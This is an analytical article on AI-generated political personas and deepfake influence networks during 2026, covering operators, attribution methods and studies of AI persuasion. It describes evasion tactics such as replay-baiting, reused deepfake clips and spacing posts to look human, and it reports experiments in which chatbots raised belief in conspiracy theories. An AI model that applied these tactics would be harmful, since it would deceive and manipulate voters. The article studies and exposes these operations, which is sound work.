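Many people would accept the money. *Pay to Say* (2026) reports a sting by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. An operator who already poses as an invented soldier would presumably have fewer scruples and no reputation to lose.

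The timing of the posts might still reveal a political client. If clusters of accounts with different faces and different products all switched to the same candidate on the same day, somebody probably sent them instructions, unless they were all reacting to the same news. Researchers could check this with a dated list of every video from the 304 accounts, but neither TikTok nor the Times has published one.

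## May to November 2026: similar networks and what was learned of their operators

In the seven months after Hsu's article, journalists and researchers described several other groups of accounts that resembled the pro-Trump avatars, and in a few cases they found out who was responsible. No source links these cases to the 304 accounts, so they aren't evidence of who ran those accounts. They give some idea of who was doing this kind of work in 2026 and what it takes to identify an operator.

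### The student behind Emily Hart

Only one maker of an AI-generated Trump supporter seems to have given interviews in 2026: Sam, the medical student in India who invented Emily Hart, the nurse who wore sunglasses indoors. WIRED published Ej Dickson's report about Hart on April 21, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), four days after Hsu's article went online. Dickson grew suspicious of Hart's biography because few young women that conservative would choose to study and live in New York City.

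Sam told KQED that he got the idea from an AI-generated "blonde military girl" who posted pictures of herself with Trump. That sounds like Jessica Foster, though he did not name her. He first tried to make an Indian version, but he had trouble getting Google's Gemini to produce a realistic Indian woman, and he thought Indian men would spend less. He then tried a fairly generic American nurse. The first few messages she received came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies, so he made her a Trump supporter too.

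Sam did not share those politics. He and his friends used to joke that Trump's supporters were dumb. He posted against abortion and illegal immigration because divisive captions got more responses.

He also got people to replay his videos by briefly flashing a picture of Hart in a swimsuit during four-to-six-second clips of her in ordinary clothes. Men watched again and again to catch it, and Sam believed Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality. He said videos that would have had 200 or 300 views got 10,000 to 50,000. The account took three weeks to reach its first 1,000 followers, then gained roughly 14,000 more in a week.

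Sam made money from MAGA T-shirts and from Fanvue, the site that Foster's operator also used, where subscribers paid for explicit AI-generated images. Some tipped $10 or $20 for a reply. Sam made a few thousand dollars within days of opening the Fanvue account, while a part-time job in India would have paid him about $100 a month. He said that he told paying subscribers Hart was AI-generated, and that several answered that they didn't care as long as she supported Trump.

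Sam also tried a liberal character, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies from Brooklyn. She was "a complete flop", because viewers recognised her as AI and said so. This might help explain why the Times found no left-leaning avatars, but it was a single attempt by one man, and Dickson thought he had put less work into the character.

Instagram banned Hart in February for "fraudulent" activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*. Before the ban, Sam had accidentally set the location on her Facebook profile to New Delhi. A man who noticed asked whether she had been to India and warned her that it wasn't safe for women.

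An operator's admission is about the best evidence of who ran an account. Sam's income and view counts are less certain because he reported them himself, under a pseudonym. Hart is an example of a foreign-run account that posted about American politics to make money, in this case for protein powder and a possible move to the United States.

### AI-generated soldiers on TikTok

The threat-intelligence company dotNex described the accounts most like those in the Times investigation in its June report, *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026). It estimated that about 110 TikTok accounts were using AI-generated military personas to influence American opinion of the war. The accounts fell into two clusters, one posing as male soldiers on active duty and the other as servicewomen. The company thought both clusters used the same production process. It counted 3.9 million views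 and 444,000 likes, comments and shares.

dotNex judged the campaign "likely of foreign origin". That is a weak attribution even if it is right, because it would also describe Sam. A company that sells threat intelligence has a commercial reason to see a coordinated campaign where others might see several people copying a popular kind of video. Tuquero's crying soldiers for PolitiFact were similar, and nobody has established whether any of the same accounts appear in both investigations or among the 304.

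### AI "news" channels about Democratic states

Operators on YouTube used the same cheap tools to make imitation news. In August, Tani reported for Semafor on channels that claimed companies were abandoning California, New York and Illinois. They included New York Reports, Tax Exodus and @MeganWright62, the source of the false Walmart story that Trump posted in January.

A New York Reports video claimed that the bank Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida and taking $16 billion with it. Whoever made it combined local stories about the closure of a branch in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a large new office in South Florida. The video had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments when Semafor checked. Another video, with 200,000 views, claimed that JPMorgan was leaving New York for good.

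New York Reports began with an AI avatar presenting news of an economic collapse supposedly caused by the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. It later switched to what seemed to be a real narrator speaking over stock pictures, and evidently found an audience without the avatar.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Tani that since January it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed. They used YouTube's likeness protection programme, which looks for videos containing a participant's face and lets that person ask YouTube to remove them. Many of the accounts had published false or misleading AI-generated material about Newsom and California.

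The figure comes from a politician's staff and counts removals over about seven months, so it does not mean that someone ran a network of 700 accounts. A search based on Newsom's face would also miss a channel that attacked California without showing him. It would not work against an invented farm girl either, because there is no real person to complain.

Tani sent YouTube a list of channels on a Friday at the end of July. YouTube had removed them by the time the article appeared that Sunday, under a spam policy that bans using AI to mass-produce repetitive content with minimal changes. Nobody identified the operators, and nobody replied from an email address connected with New York Reports. Advertising income is the obvious motive for channels with that many views, but YouTube's spam finding, like TikTok's on the 304 accounts, does not establish whether anyone had hired the operators.

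Researchers learned a little more about a similar business on Facebook. In June, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) at McGill University described 340 pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that published AI-fabricated stories about politics, celebrities and sports. The pages sent readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to websites that earned money from advertising. The researchers checked 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians and found that 54% were false or unsupported, often because the operators had added an invented quotation to a real subject.

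The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that the operators used one template for many public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The stories attacking each party, together with the advertising, make a commercial motive much more convincing than a political one. A reader who saw only the stories attacking one party could easily have mistaken the pages for a political campaign.

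### Paid actors and paid creators

Some of the fake supporters in 2026 were human actors. In September, Tani described "ghost creators" who appeared in nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats. AI did the writing, and the videos reached millions of viewers. The operator was a video business that profited from political anger.

This reverses the method of the pro-Trump avatars, since a real person is speaking words that AI may have written. Software that detects generated faces would not flag the videos. TikTok's labelling rule wouldn't help much either, because footage of an actor reading a chatbot's script is not an AI-generated image.

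Later that month, in the Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 per post for videos about the cost of living.

One of them appeared on TikTok as Drew, a young man near Dallas struggling with his grocery bills. A video he posted in May, comparing the cost of living in Texas and California, got nearly three million views. His LinkedIn profile showed that he was from Utah and had a different name. In late June he posted, and later deleted, a confession that all of it was paid for and that he did not live in Texas.

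The evidence here is much stronger than in most avatar cases, because a participant admitted the payment and reporters could compare his persona with his public career history. An AI-generated avatar has no career history to check and cannot confess.

An avatar is also cheaper than a real person. The 304 accounts posted 11,248 videos by the earlier rough estimate, which would cost about $337,000 at $30 each, compared with $11,000 to $34,000 at Lakhani's prices for avatars. Drew's three million views suggest that some customers may still have thought a real person was worth the extra cost.

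Bensinger and Thompson found similar campaigns for other causes. Organisers had paid ordinary people to promote a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and to call for tighter regulation of AI. In early September an unidentified non-profit group was offering up to $1,500 for videos that supported "mail voting working correctly".

In April, Hsu had found no left-leaning equivalent of the avatars. The affordability campaign isn't quite one, since its creators were real people. But Drew was a false persona with a hidden sponsor, and viewers had no better chance of finding that out than of learning who was behind the AI-generated voter from Texas.

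### Stolen faces in the US-Canada trade war

*Stolen Faces*, which the McGill centre published on November 12, gives the most thorough account of any of the later cases. Steel identified at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, that used deepfakes of real influencers to talk about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August 7 and November 4, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays.

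The operators took a clip of a real person, replaced the voice with an AI-generated one and redrew the lips to match. In June, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account named Raven showed her appearing to discuss American tariffs, Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. The operator had made the 200-second video by repeating the first 21 seconds of hers, forwards and backwards.

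The researchers lined up the forged video with the original and calculated how closely the pixels in each part of the face matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median score was 0.90 for Hetherington's hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth.

Real footage probably helped the operators avoid detection. TikTok had put an AI label on only 4% of the videos that used real creators' footage, and the operators had not disclosed AI use on any of them.

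Most of the videos (84%) were about Canada, and the trade war accounted for 71% of the views. The most popular story was an invented 48-hour ultimatum from Trump. According to CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026), these videos falsely claimed that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had responded by cancelling $8 billion in American defence contracts. The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts and got 5.1 million plays.

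### How the researchers linked the accounts

Steel found the network by searching TikTok and Instagram for the same video format, titles, captions and typing errors. Times reporters had relied on similar clues, including the biography that began "Of you support Trump". Unlike the Times, the McGill researchers published side-by-side videos and named example accounts, so outsiders can examine at least some of the evidence.

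In eight days in October, one Instagram account posted six videos made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. His head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in all six, but the script is different each time. In one he says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

The operators reused one face with different words, while the makers of the "made a friend" videos used the same words with different faces. Both methods save work but leave a repeated face or wording that an investigator can match.

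The figures also suggest that the operators expanded the network by adding accounts and hardly changed how often each one posted. At the start, three active accounts posted two videos a day between them. By the end, 157 accounts posted 108 a day, which is still about 0.7 videos per account. Someone trying to avoid attention might well do that, since an account that posts a video every day or two looks more like a person than one that posts fifty in that time.

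This kind of search has the same weaknesses as the Times's, since it depends on repeated captions and mistakes. Steel thought the count was probably too low, partly because the network was still growing when data collection ended.

### Where the operators were

Steel concluded that the network's operators were "almost certainly" outside North America. The main evidence is when they posted videos and registered accounts. The times did not fit North American time zones, and activity dropped during the night in East and Southeast Asia.

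This is persuasive because an operator in Canada would have had to stop work in the middle of every day and work through the night. If the operators slept from 1 a.m. to 7 a.m. in Beijing, for example, their break would have fallen between 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. in Toronto and between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. in Vancouver for most of the period.

Scheduling software can post a video at any hour, so posting times can mislead. But someone scheduling videos for Canadians would probably choose the hours when Canadians are on their phones, and would have no reason to skip the afternoon. The registration times fit the same pattern, and few people would think to disguise those.

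There is much less evidence for a particular country. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China, and Instagram listed Raven's account as based there. Steel called this the only lead on a country. However, people use phones in Chinese in many places. The researchers did not name an operator or attribute the network to the Chinese government.

Nobody has published a timetable of this kind for the 304 pro-Trump accounts. Such a timetable would be a good test of whether the accounts' bad English came from abroad.

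### What the network was for

Steel found no visible way for the network to make money, which is unusual. The centre's other investigations that year had included the Facebook pages with advertising, as well as 20 YouTube channels that promoted secession to Albertans.

The follower counts support this. Most of the network's TikTok followers were in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467). If these 30,522 were more than half of the total, the 257 TikTok accounts had fewer than about 61,000 followers between them, or under 240 each on average, so at most six could have had the 10,000 that TikTok requires for its creator payments. Several of the pro-Trump accounts had more than 35,000 each.

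The videos still averaged about 6,900 plays each, presumably because most were on TikTok, where an account can reach viewers without having followers.

CityNews reported that the accounts did not promote any foreign government's position either. They took both sides of the trade dispute, and the same narrator could be Canadian in one video and American in the next. The researchers suggested that the operators might have been building audiences to use later, testing a tool or service, or working for someone who wanted to influence Canadians.

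The contradictory scripts are some evidence against a client with a definite position, who would be unlikely to pay for videos arguing the opposite. A client who simply wanted Canadians to quarrel could still have wanted both kinds of video. A test of new software seems at least as likely, because a developer who wanted to know which videos spread would have good reason to try both sides. The rapid growth is consistent with all three explanations.

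All the accounts were still active on November 11, the day before the report came out. On November 13 TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). As with the 304 accounts, TikTok announced removals only after outsiders had found the accounts.

Viewers sometimes find fake videos too. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, interviewed Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old who comments on Alberta's politics and has hundreds of thousands of followers. In October, some of them sent him videos in which an AI voice had replaced his own. It isn't clear whether those videos came from the same network. Bennett's followers could tell that something was wrong because they knew his voice and his views, but viewers have no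 such knowledge of a woman who never existed.

### Chinese-linked accounts posing as American voters

Spamouflage, the operation that created the pro-Trump persona Harlan in 2024, is one of the very few political networks for which investigators have firmly identified the organisation behind it. On October 30, 2026, four days before the midterms, Graphika published a follow-up to its earlier report, describing three sets of X accounts that it linked to Spamouflage.

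The first was a single account, @speedysmm4547, with 13,700 followers. It had been posting divisive material about American politics since June 2025, including attacks on Democratic leaders. The second was a group of four accounts that promoted a conservative persona named Josiah Taylor, who had 14,700 followers. The third centred on an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. It had posted for and against Trump, and in support of the American Communist Party.

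AI played only a small part in this. Graphika mentioned one AI-generated video, which criticised the democratic process. Most of the deception consisted of giving old accounts new identities.

Graphika's attribution rests mainly on those accounts' histories. Some had attacked the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui and the spiritual group Falun Gong, which are typical targets for Spamouflage but unusual ones for a MAGA supporter. The biography of @speedysmm4547 included an instruction to follow it as the replacement for an older account, which Graphika had linked to Spamouflage before X removed it.

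English posts in all three sets also contained full-width commas and full stops, which take up as much space as a Chinese character and can be produced by Chinese-language keyboards. That suggests somebody who types in Chinese, but more than a billion people could do that, so the punctuation is useful only in combination with the histories. Graphika also found that most of the engagement came from accounts inside each network, which is good evidence of fakery but doesn't identify the people responsible.

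An account's history does not prove who runs it now, because accounts change hands. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Graphika thought the operators had bought, hijacked or otherwise taken over the Philippine culture account, but could not determine which. Someone could also have bought an old Spamouflage account, but it is unlikely that four such accounts all found new owners who happened to want to promote Josiah Taylor. Graphika was suitably cautious in calling @speedysmm4547 "likely" linked.

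Linking Spamouflage to the Chinese state requires separate evidence, some of which comes from the platforms. Meta told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that it had removed thousands of accounts and pages after linking separate clusters to a single operation, which it attributed to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that China "has never and will never interfere" in American elections.

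This attribution took several organisations years of tracking, and it depended on the operators repeatedly targeting the same Chinese enemies. A new operation that posted only about Trump would give investigators far less evidence.

### The same material from different kinds of operators

State-linked and commercial work can also overlap within one operation. In another investigation, Graphika linked 47 YouTube channels and 21 accounts on other platforms to Spamouflage. All of them had posted the same video, which suggested that the American president had started the Iran war to distract the public.

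The Facebook accounts in that set came from a supplier that mostly used the name Salva Store. It advertised accounts and social media services on YouTube and Telegram, and Graphika concluded with high confidence that the supplier was in Bangladesh. An investigator who asked only who had created the accounts would have correctly identified a small business selling to anyone who paid, but would have missed the Chinese operation using the accounts.

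Nearly all of these networks repeated material. The ghost creators' nearly identical videos came from a business, and so did the reusable template for Canadian politicians. A progressive group paid more than 100 people to talk about the same subject. Spamouflage put one video on dozens of accounts. In each case, repetition was probably just the easiest way to fill many accounts, whether the operator was a government or a student selling pictures.

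Steel found 293 of the accounts through shared scripts, which are good evidence that accounts have something in common. But investigators identified operators in other ways. Sam talked to reporters, Drew confessed on TikTok, and the people behind Spamouflage kept accounts that had once attacked Guo Wengui. Any of these kinds of operator could have made the ten AI-generated women in fatigues, who share identical misplaced pauses.

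## What is known about the effect on political opinion

Hsu reported that by April 2026, several of the pro-Trump accounts had more than 35,000 followers and some of their posts had more than 500,000 views. The number of American voters who watched any one video was almost certainly much lower than its view count.

Both figures describe the most successful accounts, and Hsu did not report how a typical one did. Some of the views may have come from bots. The real viewers could have been people who can't vote in American elections, such as minors or foreigners, and only TikTok would know where they were. Someone who watched four of the videos also counts at least four times in any total.

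A post's view count can be much higher than the number of people whose votes it might change. As an invented example, suppose a post had 500,000 views, bots supplied 20% of them, and 70% of the rest came from different people in the United States. That leaves 280,000 people. If nine in ten of them already supported Trump or could not vote, the post reached about 28,000 people whose votes it might have changed. The number could be even lower, because TikTok's feed favours viewers who have liked similar videos.

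Hsu did not give the total views for all 304 accounts, but figures from two later networks allow a rough estimate. The accounts of AI-generated soldiers that dotNex counted averaged about 35,000 views each, and the deepfake accounts in Steel's Canadian investigation averaged about 75,000. At those rates, 304 accounts would have had between 11 million and 23 million views, though the true total could easily be outside that range. For comparison, Drew, the paid creator who pretended to live in Texas, got nearly three million views with one video.

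### What the comments can prove

The researchers who told Hsu that many users seemed to believe the avatars were real based this on the comments. Some comments are good evidence of this. The man who asked Jessica Foster why she never replied presumably thought she was a real person. But a comment that only answers an avatar's question, such as "Ohio", is weaker evidence, because a viewer can answer without considering whether the woman is real.

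Commenters are also not typical of the audience. Viewers who recognised a fake could scroll past without commenting, so the comments would make the audience look more gullible than it was. Others may have known and not minded, like the subscribers who told Sam they didn't care that Emily Hart was AI-generated.

Even a sincere comment is weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who responds to a call for Trump supporters probably supported him already. To find out whether the avatars changed opinions, researchers would need to show the videos to randomly chosen people and compare their views with those of people who had not seen them.

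### The illusion of consensus, step by step

Andrew Yoon worried that the sheer number of videos would "give a false sense of a majority opinion". For this to affect an election, viewers must first see many apparent Trump supporters and take them for separate people who formed their opinions independently. They must then overestimate how many Americans agree. Finally, some must change their own views, or become more willing to speak if they agree with the videos and less willing if they don't. Hsu's article does not cite an experiment on any of these steps.

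Some people surely saw the avatars, since one evening of searching filled the Tynan Files writer's feed with them. But nobody outside TikTok knows how many an ordinary viewer saw, and seeing just one might have made no impression.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that 39% of participants who saw an unlabeled written political message thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. These figures are only a rough guide to videos, because a realistic face might convince more people than text does, or its flaws might reveal that it is AI-generated.

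Viewers who heard the same script twice in a row could also realise that the avatars were not independent. TikTok's practice of separating similar videos might help the operator, because viewers are less likely to notice the copying if they hear the same line from different avatars days apart.

An example shows why independence matters in the third step. A hypothetical viewer judges public opinion by counting the people in her feed. She has seen 20 real people talk about Trump, and half of them support him. If she then sees ten pro-Trump avatars and counts each one as a person, her estimate of his support rises from 50% to 20 out of 30, or 67%. If she realises that one operator made all ten and counts them as a single supporter, her estimate is 11 out of 21, or 52%.

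However, the feed would probably show the ten avatars to people who already see mostly Trump supporters. For someone who sees 18 Trump supporters among 20 people, the avatars would raise the share from 90% to 93% (28 of 30). The avatars would therefore least affect the impressions of the people most likely to see them. That seems a serious weakness in the argument, unless the operators found a way to reach people with more mixed feeds.

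The last step has some support from classic psychology. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line roughly a third of the time when a group of actors had just given the same answer. But Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the group, while a TikTok user who sees ten AI-generated women in fatigues express the same opinion can disagree privately.

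### Changing what people talk about

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who studied the 2024 bots, points out that propagandists can also target policymakers, who may mistake an online conversation for public opinion. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren describe their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories.

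The researchers followed 11 false stories about purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. They tracked each story by measuring what share of the X posts that mentioned Zelensky also contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", which hardly anyone had used alongside his name before the Russians did. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of the posts about Zelensky were about that story.

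The figure is large, but it measures attention to the false story about a Cartier shopping trip, not belief in it. It would presumably include people who posted that the story was nonsense. The Russians also paid influencers with existing audiences to help, whereas many of the avatars claimed to be new.

Researchers could not track most of the avatars' lines this way, because millions of real people also say they support Trump. The exception is the platinum blonde's story about Newsom, drug money and cartels. Researchers could count how often people connected those subjects before and after Trump reposted her, but his own followers would probably account for most of any increase.

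### Experiments with chatbots

Hsu also wrote that "in politics, AI can meaningfully shift voter opinion". This is true in general, but the strongest evidence comes from people who exchanged written messages with a chatbot.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, analysing 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, then rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes.

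Compared with a non-political chat, talking with ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, with elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 points, and with AI by about 13. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. In a second experiment, the researchers made AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

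The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" is nine words long and gives no reason to support him. An avatar also can't find out why a particular viewer dislikes Trump and respond.

Other experiments show that chatbots can change more than opinions about policy. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that conversations with AI before recent American, Canadian and Polish national elections had effects on voters several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

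Chatbots can persuade people without being truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbots could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. But promoting the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, and a later correction undid the change in belief.

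These results are about persuasion in a fairly strict sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An account that poses as a farm girl and offers friendship is mostly manipulation.

The distinction also affects what an AI label could achieve. In the experiment with written messages, telling people that AI was the author did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. The quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. But an avatar who says she is one of millions of Trump supporters relies on viewers believing she is real, so a label might weaken her message far more, which would be worth testing directly.

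### Experiments with short videos

Some researchers have tested videos, though with real people in them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), one group watched a 43-second video of an advocate arguing for immigration, another discussed immigration with a chatbot, and a third watched a video unrelated to politics.

The experiment is a poor guide to the avatars' effect on opinion, even though the advocate's video was short enough for TikTok. The advocate gave arguments, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards. The participants were also taking a survey and had little reason to skip the video, whereas TikTok users can scroll past an avatar's clip to the next one.

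For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some of the creators mostly discussed politics, while others mentioned it occasionally. A comparison group followed creators with no political content.

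The main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about what the creators had posted. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in total. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left than the comparison group's. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group to further left than about 54% of it.

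That change is small, but Chmel and colleagues note that it is larger than the usual effect of campaign messages. Followers of the mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The creators who rarely mentioned politics probably had a larger effect per political video, apparently because their followers trusted them more.

This is better evidence that a pro-Trump influencer could change votes than the chatbot experiments are, and it makes the avatars' posts about sports and entertainment look more useful. But unlike the avatars of 2026, the creators were real people whom followers got to know over months, and some of their videos explained policy. The account that Hsu's colleagues followed had posted only 37 videos, and its avatar's appearance had changed six times. It is hard for followers to form a bond with an avatar when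 features such as her eye colour keep changing.

The effects also seemed larger when the creators' politics differed from the viewer's, but the avatars that invited Trump supporters to name their state were mostly aimed at people who already agreed with their message.

### Persuasion that people did not ask for

Almost all the participants in these studies had agreed to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in a specially built chatbot that people used for other reasons. Over eight weeks, the chatbot argued against participants' views on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

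The experiment had 3,160 participants. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla's hidden chatbot is a closer parallel to the avatars than a debate is, because a TikTok user who opens the app for entertainment has not asked to hear about Trump. The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot gets few chances to discuss a topic that rarely comes up, whereas an avatar can start talking about Trump immediately. Still, the result suggests that large effects from experimental conversations will mostly disappear when people are busy with something else.

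Several writers had reached similar conclusions before the election. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, and describes how Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft plans for theirs, but she considers it uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Similarly, the avatars' low price of $1 to $3 a post explains why there are so many of them, but doesn't show whether they influence political opinion.

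In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over to the real world, though this is surprisingly hard to know. Linch counts attempts to change people's sense of what everyone else thinks as persuasion. One-on-one experiments with chatbots do not measure that, so they can't settle whether Yoon was right.

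### Assessments after the midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads, and the Republican Party then suffered heavy losses.

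The NPR article *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won the Senate race in Texas.

Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli argued that the results showed no sign of AI persuasion. He reasoned that if AI messages had changed minds, the side that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cited a campaign that sent chatbot text messages to voters, only 1.7% of whom replied.

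The text messages are the better evidence, because they show directly that most people won't talk to a political chatbot. People don't often start such conversations themselves either. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election.

The argument based on polls is weaker. Polls would have counted any voters whom AI ads had persuaded by October, so those voters would not have appeared as a late surprise. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its videos.

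None of this evidence directly measures the avatars' effect. The ads came from campaigns and their allies, and TikTok said in April that it was removing the 304 accounts. If it did, most voters had more than six months to forget the accounts before voting.

Election results could not reveal an effect of a plausible size. If two million American voters saw the avatars and 1% of them changed their vote, as with Kalla's hidden chatbot, that would be 20,000 people, or about 46 in each of the 435 House districts. An effect that small could decide an extremely close race, but nobody could detect it when the polling error is four points.

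Tadepalli's other evidence came from foreign operations that had used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject had attracted much engagement from real people, and many had replied to their own posts because nobody else did. The pro-Trump avatars did better, since real people evidently talked to them and the president reposted one. But this is far from proof that they changed anyone's vote.

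### Harms that do not depend on changing anyone's mind

A video can matter in an election without persuading any opponents. The Star described the avatars as part of efforts to energise Trump's existing supporters, who might then donate, argue with relatives or turn out to vote. An account that mostly reaches people who already agree with its message is much better suited to energising supporters than to persuading opponents.

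The evidence that such videos lead people to act is thin. Chmel and colleagues found no significant effect of following progressive creators on voter registration, turnout or attendance at protests, although turnout in 2024 was already unusually high. The experiments in which AI did lead people to act used conversations. Voting also takes considerably more effort than naming your state under a video.

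For the accounts that looked like romance scams, financial loss is a more plausible harm than a changed election result. Fraud can succeed without changing anyone's political opinion. A man who sends money to an invented female soldier loses it whether or not he votes, and agreeing with her about Trump may only make him easier to cheat. Someone who buys a subscription from a woman who doesn't exist might never discover the deception.

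The avatars could also make people suspicious of real Trump supporters. A woman who uses a wheelchair and posts a video in a red hat may now find strangers telling her she is AI-generated. She can't easily prove otherwise, since an avatar can also claim to be real. Her opponents would have a convenient reason to ignore her, and they might underestimate how many people agree with her, the opposite of the mistake Yoon feared.
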